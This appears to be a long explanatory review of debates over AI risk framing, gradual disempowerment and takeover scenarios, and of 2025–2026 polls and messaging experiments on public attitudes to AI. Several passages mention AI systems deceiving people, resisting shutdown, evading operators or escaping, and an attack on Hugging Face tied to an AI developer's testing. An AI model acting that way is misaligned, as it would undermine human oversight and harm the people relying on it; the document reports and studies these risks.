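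The labels have also led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superintelligence was no threat to humanity, since few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at the time.

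### Is extinction still a "long-term" risk?

"Long-term" has become a misleading label for extinction risk, because many of those who warn of extinction in 2026 say it could happen within years. Hubinger's estimate covered a decade, and Amodei's warning about an AI takeover of the internet covered a year at most. For someone who accepts timescales like these, extinction is more urgent than the slow erosion of privacy.

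Other people expect AGI to take decades. Assuming it arrives by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters typically expect it around the middle of the century. Ten of the podcast guests whose arguments Koçak and colleagues analysed saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Any catastrophe might also come much later than AGI, or never.

The label "long-term" favours one side's forecast of when the harm will come, while "extinction" and "loss of control" name an outcome and leave the date open. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that anyone who still uses "near-term" or "long-term" say whether they mean the technology or its effects, and state the beliefs behind their priorities.

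### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split between the two groups a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about current problems, because the policies, research directions and working relationships that people develop now could shape what happens later. For example, a law that makes companies report failures of biased software could later make them report an escaped AI agent. They also argued that people who work on current problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

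This gives each group a reason to read the other's work, but not a way to settle on a policy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose using an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. They say this approach helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible, and they recommend it when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon.

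The two groups first look for a measure that each would support for its own reasons, then state it precisely and campaign for it together. Stix and Maas give the example of norms for publishing AI research that criminals could misuse. Some researchers would support the norms to protect vulnerable people from abuse and fraud, and others because they fear the open release of much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas suggest this approach might also work for military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities covertly shape what people think and do.

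They support the case for unity with three episodes from the history of technology. They argue that nanotechnology researchers missed a chance to influence policy when they quarrelled in public in the early 2000s. Biologists agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering at a conference in 1975. Scientists who opposed missile defences largely agreed on policy and helped prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Three selected cases can't show that unity caused the different outcomes, because the technologies and the politics also differed.

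Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement may break down without warning when AI changes, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. Acting early may also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. The worst result is agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and makes the remaining differences harder to see.

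Dodds and people who fear loss of control both support compulsory testing of AI models before release, but a test that detects sexualised images will not show whether a model can evade its operators. Until they agree on which tests to require, they have not agreed on a policy.

### Two routes to an existential catastrophe

Stix and Maas's approach would let people cooperate while keeping concerns about present harms and long-term risks separate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

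Decisive existential risk, in her terms, is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

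Accumulative existential risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Her thought experiment imagines 2040, when fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public discussion nearly impossible, and hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. The scenario illustrates how such harms might combine, but it is not evidence that they will.

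Some definitions of catastrophe exclude a combination of events that is bad only in sum. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". A definition that specifies only the result would include both kinds, so a campaigner against surveillance and a researcher who fears superintelligence can both use it to ask whether a harm could become permanent.

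Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people as workers, customers and taxpayers. That dependence gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably well off.

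If AI does most work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not. The companies that gain can use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people. This can happen without a sudden leap in ability or any AI system planning a takeover, so Kulveit and colleagues do not think that making each AI system do what its designers want would be enough.

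Disempowerment by AI can be relative or absolute. In the milder, relative form, people may stay comfortable or even grow richer, but they have less and less say in what the economy does, even as growth figures look excellent. In the harsher, absolute form, people struggle to afford necessities, partly because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the absolute form as gradual loss of control. It concludes that, because no single system or event would be responsible, much of the remedy would lie in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's basic needs.

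### From lost jobs to lost influence

The economic part of this argument can be laid out as a chain that begins with a present harm.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Employers replace some workers with AI | Some, though it is often unclear whether AI caused a particular lay-off |
| 2. AI replaces people in most kinds of work, including newly created work | None yet |
| 3. Wages dry up and households lose spending power | Follows from link 2, unless people live on benefits or on income from investments |
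| 4. Governments live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to represent citizens | Indirect and disputed |
| 5. Citizens can no longer reverse the change | None |

History counts against link 2. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, through repeated waves of new machinery. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, which AI may also be able to do. Their argument is reasonable for a technology without a close precedent, but it is still a forecast.

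The closest evidence for link 4 comes from countries whose governments depend on oil revenue. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following countries over a much longer period.

A chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If links 2 to 5 each had, to use an invented figure, a 70 per cent chance of holding given the links before, the chance that all four would hold would be about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A 24 per cent chance of a permanent loss would still be alarming. Kulveit and colleagues also describe routes through culture and the state, so one broken link in the economy would not make people safe.

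Setting out the links helps people with different worries find where they disagree. A trade unionist may care only about link 1 and a philosopher only about link 5, but who receives the income at link 3 affects them both.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment. He objects that almost all the feedback in them makes matters worse, and argues that both accounts give too little weight to people who notice what is happening, organise and fight back.

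Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American film and television writers who went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. He argues that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also thinks disempowerment is unlikely to spread evenly across the world, because the European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of social protection, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of both the economy and the technology.

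He calls his alternative a "social singularity", the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Predictions of superintelligence could then prove false because they frightened people into stopping it.

The bills to ban superintelligence and the election campaigns about data centres suggest that the public is not passive. But people were reacting to visible things, such as a break-in, a resignation and a large building near their homes. If governments slowly come to need their citizens less, there might never be an event that prompts people to protest.

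Resistance can also fail. Jedlička says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a revolt against AI might strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppressed it. He also allows that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker one to doubt that it would happen.

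### Are ordinary words and institutions enough?

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor question whether AI needs a special vocabulary of catastrophe. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without escaping human control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into useful products and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit.

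Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have time to adapt to AI. They favour familiar controls, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access, along with policies that help society withstand failures. On this view, legislators can discuss AI in the language they already use for product safety, negligence and monopoly, and can leave "superintelligence" out of the law.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence both for and against this position. Ordinary security terms such as "intrusion" describe it well, and better isolation and monitoring are ordinary remedies. But slow adoption does not protect against a system that does damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI also failed to notice the attack, even though it was one of the world's best-resourced AI developers.

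AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, takes a position in between. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that the organisation takes risks on every timescale seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence and AGI receive when highly capable models already need governing.

### Do the camps disagree about facts, forecasts or values?

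Some people think power and values divide those who focus on present harms from those who focus on long-term risks, so a shared vocabulary would only hide the dispute. Kasirzadeh notes that several leading writers on sudden catastrophe subscribe to longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a moral priority, or related philosophies. Some people who work on present harms find these philosophies objectionable or irrelevant. Prunkl and Whittlestone add that a person who believes in helping the worst off first will probably work on social justice, however likely extinction is.

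The division can be sharp. In 2023, Hinton told CNN that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, and that hers were not "existentially serious". They could agree on every definition of existential risk and present harm and still disagree about which deserved the next hearing. Changing the terms also wouldn't resolve the complaint that executives dominate the discussion.

*Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), the study of podcast guests by Koçak and colleagues, offers some evidence about how much values matter. It covers 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke a summary of each guest's views into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version, yielding 1,943 conclusions in total.

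The pairs matched optimists with pessimists on existential risk, jobs, and human relationships, and included speakers who had never met. For each pair, the models checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they searched for the premises that clashed. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a different disagreement.

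Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs on existential risk, 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on relationships. Many of the apparent opponents on jobs and relationships were therefore making different claims that could both be true. The table shows the average share of each type of disagreement among the pairs that contradicted each other.

| Topic | Causes | Forecasts | Present facts | Values |
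|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| Jobs | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Relationships | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

The figures are shares of root disagreements, except the 33.4 per cent for relationships, which the paper describes as a share of all disagreements. Definitions account for most of the rest.

People seem to disagree about jobs and existential risk in much the same way, although critics often treat the first as a real problem and the second as a fantasy. In both debates, the disagreement is mainly about causes and predictions. Speakers cited many present facts but seldom disputed them.

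Two of the podcast's guests, Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and evidence could in principle settle both questions. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action to help those it harms, which more data would not settle.

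The results depend heavily on the models' judgement. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later sorting of disagreements. The low figure for values has some independent support. Koçak and colleagues cite a project that brought opposing experts together for months, long enough for differences in values to emerge. It also traced their disagreement to causes and forecasts, and the experts' views barely converged.

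Neither study refutes the objection about power and values. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists about the same risk, not people who put bias first with people who put extinction first, and values seem most likely to matter in a dispute over priorities. Their speakers were guests on a podcast that tends to feature prominent technologists and researchers. People wrongly accused of fraud because of an algorithm might disagree in quite different ways.

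## What do citizens understand and fear, and how much depends on the question?

Most citizens have heard of AI and many are worried about it, but there is little evidence that they know what AGI or superintelligence means. In American polls from 2026, large majorities want companies to slow down and the government to impose rules, yet hardly anyone names AI as the country's top issue. Answers about unfamiliar proposals, such as a ban on superintelligence, depend heavily on how the pollster asks.

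### What people think AI is

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. People answered in their own words, and researchers sorted the answers into categories. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29 per cent named chatbots, 8 per cent robots or science fiction, 7 per cent images and videos, and 6 per cent generative AI or large language models. Neither AGI nor superintelligence was among the categories that reached 3 per cent. Two people who tell a pollster that AI worries them can therefore mean different things, if one is picturing a chatbot and the other *The Terminator*.

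Many people know the word "AI" without knowing much about it. Across 25 countries in spring 2025, Pew Research Center found that a median of 34 per cent of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47 per cent a little and 14 per cent nothing. In a global study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, two-thirds of people used AI regularly, but about half felt they did not understand it or know when and how it was being used (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*).

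There is less evidence about how well people understand the word "superintelligence". In an earlier American poll by Public First, a British research firm, 44 per cent said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence. This is only an indirect measure of understanding, because a person can know the word without knowing what the companies intend. Pollsters who ask about superintelligence usually supply a definition, so the answers show what people think of that definition.

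Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes a more detailed test of knowledge. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited. Respondents judged whether AI could already do each of 16 things. About a quarter got at least 12 right, 61 per cent between 8 and 11, and 15 per cent 7 or fewer. Just under half were right about whether AI can deceive people, and fewer were right about whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

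High scorers were more worried. Of these, 79 per cent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop AI that far exceeds human ability, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. However, the quiz counted the belief that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown as knowledge, which gave an advantage to anyone who already thought AI was dangerous. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert tended to have views similar to low scorers', so the result depends on whether a pollster tests knowledge or asks people to rate their own.

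Even people who work with AI struggle to make sense of it. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They also used software to group millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by topic, and asked the professionals what they made of the topics. The professionals had trouble keeping up with new information, discussing AI with other groups, deciding who was responsible for its effects, and weighing competing goals.

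Anthis and colleagues found that the frames people use belong to three debates. The first is about whether engineers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from enormous amounts of computing. The second is about whether AI is a tool or something like a mind. The third is about how people should use AI, and especially whether to slow its development down or speed it up. The study did not sample the general public, so it cannot show how many citizens hold each view. But it helps explain why a short description of AI in a survey can affect the answers, since the description may favor one side of these debates.

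### What people worry about

On 30 September 2026, soon after the resignations and warnings at AI companies, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned). When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

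People also put human misuse first when they rate a longer list of concerns. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes a survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning. In October 2025 the organisation asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned), after reading at least a one-sentence definition of each. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job losses. The suffering of AI systems came last. Superintelligence was outside the top four, though its average rating was above 2 (somewhat concerned).

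The exact order is not very informative, because many of the averages were close together. People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Many participants may therefore have had one overall feeling about AI instead of 16 separate opinions. Participants also worried more about society than about themselves. Over half chose one of the two highest levels of concern for society, but only 35 per cent did so for their own lives.

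In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its press release, *On the Razor's Edge*, reports that people expect AI to worsen almost everything they care about, including their relationships, their children's chances of finding work, and social inequality. AI itself ranked low among their worries, according to a summary on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, also titled *On the Razor's Edge*, but ChatGPT wrote that summary and it is weak evidence on its own. The two findings can both be true, because a parent may worry about a child's career, and blame AI when asked about it, without listing AI as a problem.

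The foundation also identified five groups that it thinks are close to taking civic action on AI. It has an interest in finding such groups. Two of its staff co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which looks for ways of talking about AI risk that will mobilise the public.

### Has fear of extinction grown since 2023?

In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 4 per cent of adults would choose AI and 42 per cent nuclear war. Asteroids, climate change and pandemics also came ahead of AI.

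More people took the danger seriously than the 4 per cent figure suggests, since someone who gave AI a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity would still have picked nuclear war if that seemed more likely. In the same poll, an estimated 22 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9 per cent thought so for the next 10 years. But 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

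The closest later comparison of AI with other dangers is a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. This does not show that concern rose from 4 per cent to a third, because Public First asked about concerns in general and let people count AI as one of several, whereas Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of extinction.

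A YouGov poll from spring 2023, cited by Rethink Priorities, allows a closer comparison on concern about survival. In that poll, 18 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and 28 per cent somewhat concerned, that AI might end the human race. The total of 46 per cent is 27 points below Quinnipiac's figure for September 2026. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, which is a weaker claim than ending the human race. But the share who were very concerned more than doubled, and wording is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

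### Support for rules is broader than concern

More Americans want rules for AI than fear that it threatens human survival. Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails, and 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of AI, 30 per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

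Two weeks earlier, CBS News and the polling company YouGov had surveyed 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most wanted AI development slowed and very few wanted it stopped. The two polls may differ on stopping because Quinnipiac's option was a halt that would end after an evaluation, which people could find much easier to accept than stopping outright.

In October the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about pace in a different way. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. *استطلاع*, a report of the same poll in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, adds that 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought it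 too fast. Around 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers.

### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

Polls that measure salience produce very different results depending on what respondents have to do. All the results in the table except Public First's are for American voters.

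| Poll | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News exit poll, November 2026 | Rated AI data centres as a factor in their vote | More than half called them a major factor |
| Public First, June 2026 (15 countries) | Ranked their top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third included AI development |
| AP Voter Poll, November 2026 | Rated AI as a factor in their vote | About a quarter called it "crucial" |
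| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Chose their top two issues from a list of 16 | 4% chose AI, 1% as their first choice |

Voters can call any number of issues major factors, so that kind of question produces large figures. Times Leader's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* reports that about 9 in 10 of the roughly 100,000 voters in the AP poll called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. When respondents can choose only a few issues, they have to prioritise. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 46 per cent put the cost of living in their top two, more than ten times the share for AI. That survey took place before the attack on Hugging Face, and more people might have chosen AI in the autumn. When voters in the CBS exit poll picked a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS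 News (2026).

Lau and colleagues, who saw a mandate on AI in the exit-poll figure, attribute it to NBC. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports much the same result from its own exit poll, but the two networks have shared exit-poll data in past elections, so this may be a single finding. Either way, the question combined AI with data centres, and Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres had risen from 42 to 63 per cent between December 2025 and July 2026.

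The AP poll's questions about AI did not mention data centres. About 6 in 10 voters thought AI would hurt society more than help it, but only a quarter of all voters considered AI crucial to their vote, so most of those who expected harm did not.

Some news reports treat opposition as if it were salience. One example is the headline of *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), which reports on a Bryson Gillette study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

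### How a description changes the answer

Comparing two polls from early 2023 suggests that the words used to describe AI can strongly affect people's answers. Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9 per cent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question about two months later, an estimated 48 per cent expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's phrase may have led people to imagine a hostile machine. In Anthis and colleagues' terms, the phrase describes AI as a mind, not a tool.

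Other differences could explain part of the gap. Rethink Priorities offered more answer options, and only 19 per cent of its respondents were neutral, while 46 per cent of Monmouth's expected equal good and harm. The two organisations also drew their samples differently. Even when they asked in nearly identical words whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, their results differed by 15 points, with 70 per cent of Rethink Priorities' respondents and 55 per cent of Monmouth's saying yes.

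YouGov's questions on the pause letter of March 2023 also show that wording sometimes matters little. Support for a pause was between 58 and 61 per cent in three versions, one of which included a short statement of the case against. Rethink Priorities tried to put less pressure on respondents by saying that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where a YouGov version had said more than 1,000, and by briefly giving the view of leaders who disagreed. It estimated that 51 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent against, so support was lower but still about twice the opposition.

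Bryson Gillette gave respondents much longer descriptions. Before asking about "superhuman AI", it told them that such systems would significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. It listed abilities such as making scientific discoveries and outmanoeuvring human organisations. It also said that many AI researchers believed superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The text mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, but the claim about speed is disputed, and respondents who had never thought about the subject probably relied on it.

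### Does the question mention a cost?

Many polls let people support competing goals without choosing between them. In the CBS poll, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, and most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both are possible if China slows down even more, but neither government can count on that. A legislator who looked at only one answer could cite the poll to support either a pause or a race with China.

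Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did mention that they might slow AI development. But if 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, most respondents may have welcomed a slowdown. A harder test of their support would mention a consequence they would regret, such as slower economic growth, later medical treatments or a Chinese lead in AI.

In the AP-NORC poll, people rated several goals separately. About half considered it very important for the government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. Both figures are well below the 8 in 10 for human control, so people seem to have priorities. But they did not have to choose between the goals, so the ratings do not show how many would accept a Chinese lead in return for more control.

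### How pollsters record small probabilities

Survey respondents who estimate the chance of a catastrophe can choose only from the answers offered. GovAI's *Appendix B* contains the questionnaire for a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published in 2019. Respondents used a slider with seven bands to say how likely various global risks were within ten years. The researchers recorded a single value for each band, such as 2.5 per cent for the lowest, "less than 5% chance".

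A respondent who put the chance at one in a million would have been recorded as putting it at one in 40. Suppose 90 people out of 100 think an event is practically impossible and 10 give it an even chance. Their true average is 5 per cent, but with these bands the recorded average would be 7.25 per cent (0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 50).

This makes little difference for risks that people consider fairly likely. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives an average of 45 per cent for harmful consequences of AI, compared with 68 per cent for cyberattacks. It matters much more for extinction, where experts may disagree over whether the chance is 1 per cent or one in 100,000, because both answers fall into the lowest band.

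A different problem is that people disagree about what probability words such as "likely" stand for. Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. When YouGov set no limit in 2023, 44 per cent of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities, using slightly different labels, got 22 per cent for the next 50 years and 9 per cent for the next 10. The 10-year figure is the least likely to make headlines, but it would be the most useful to a politician deciding what to do this year.

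### Two questions about preventing superintelligence

The most important difference in wording is between asking people whether they agree with a proposal and asking them to choose among several. The table compares two questions pollsters have asked Americans.

| | Agree or disagree | Choose a position |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Survey reported by PC Gamer | Bryson Gillette, September and October 2025 |
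| Question | Should regulation aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence? | How should developers go about building superhuman AI, if at all? |
| Options | Agree, disagree, don't know | From never developing it to developing it as quickly as possible |
| Result | 63% agree, 16% disagree, 21% don't know | 30% never, about 34% only once it is proven safe and controllable, 16% in between, 16% through normal business or as quickly as possible |
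| Sponsor | AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation | Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition |

According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, almost two-thirds of Americans want the government to stop superintelligence from ever being achieved. The agree-or-disagree question shows only that they accepted prevention as an aim when offered no alternative. Some may have meant "until it is safe" but had no way to say so.

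When Bryson Gillette gave people that option, only 30 per cent wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, less than half the share who agreed with prevention in the other survey. The firm adds those who would wait for proof of safety and describes the combined 64 per cent as "not bought in". That total is a fair measure of support for the same sponsor's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which also left room for later development, but not of support for a permanent ban.

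Agreement bias may also have increased the 63 per cent. Some people agree with a statement whatever it says, because agreeing is polite or takes less effort than working out an opinion. This is a particular risk with unfamiliar proposals, since people with no settled view have nothing to weigh against the statement. Suppose that 40 in every 100 respondents have never considered whether governments should prevent superintelligence. If half of them agree anyway, they add 20 points of apparent support that may disappear once they hear the opposite case. Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions".

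Bryson Gillette's survey also shows how readily people support several policies when they rate each one separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. These shares add up to well over 100 per cent, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. They might have wanted a pause now and slow development afterwards. The answers of people who work in AI or machine learning are harder to explain. Over half of them supported unrestricted development, yet the approach they supported most was heavy regulation.

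A pollster can check for agreement bias by splitting the sample at random. Half the respondents would say whether they agree that governments should prevent superintelligence, and the other half whether they agree that governments should allow companies to develop it. If 63 per cent agreed with the first statement and only 20 per cent with the second, the opposition would be real. If a majority agreed with both, neither result would be reliable enough to cite in a parliamentary debate.

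## Which messages change opinions about AI risk?

Messages about AI risk can change people's opinions, but the measured changes are mostly small, and in one large experiment they were no longer detectable two months later. When Americans compare short messages side by side, they find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction. There is little evidence for the popular explanation that people avoid thinking about death.

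### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. They therefore had to choose between messages, whereas many polls let people agree with everything. Each respondent answered 15 questions and so saw each message about three times on average.

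In this method, called maximum difference scaling, a message scores above zero if people pick it as the best more often than as the worst. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Existential risk came last, below inequality and mental health. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

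These scores only compare the messages with one another. Every respondent saw messages, so there was no control group to show how willing people would have been to act without them. Even if the messages about jobs ranked first and the extinction messages last, the scores don't show whether either made people more willing to act.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Different extinction messages might have done better, and Trippenbach and colleagues say more testing is needed.

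Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that does best in the comparison may therefore not be a good way to get people to write to a legislator.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and a third works for the communications agency Blue State. They also want governments to reduce catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to come last. But the result supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on everyday harms.

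### An experiment with a control group

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, compared people who read a political message with people who read none. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, and preregistered the experiment. About 3,300 participants formed the control group. The rest read one of three statements by a fictitious politician about AI and automation:

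- The *optimistic* statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The *pessimistic* statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The *balanced* statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene, gave two reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

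| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant effect |

The pessimistic statement clearly increased demand for intervention, which was already 64 per cent in the control group, but had no clear effect on people's willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. The results therefore support the claim in the paper's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, only for these two statements.

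The statements also affected whether people wanted any policies more than which ones they wanted. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. However, support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no significant difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. With roughly 750 people per group, the follow-up would probably have detected a lasting effect of 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed one of 3 points. An American presidential election and the collapse of the German government also took place between the two surveys. A single statement seems to have had little lasting influence, though a campaign would repeat its message many times.

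None of the statements mentioned extinction, so the experiment cannot show whether such a warning would work better or worse. It does show that a few paragraphs can easily shift people's answers about AI. Much broader descriptions can also do this. In a nationally representative online survey, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures alone, including some of menacing film robots, made no difference, but they changed the effect of the text.

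### Do arguments for existential risk persuade people?

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research project AI Impacts tested arguments for existential risk on about 570 Americans in four informal polls, with 500 people in the main one. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a second estimate.

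Ten of the arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024). One is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, without working out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The eleventh argument, a control, was only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, but the poll presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

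In the main poll of 500 participants, 20 per cent (roughly 100 people) raised their estimate, 15 per cent (roughly 75) lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 per cent. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large between the two groups would still occur about 7 per cent of the time. The evidence that the arguments persuaded people on balance is therefore weak.

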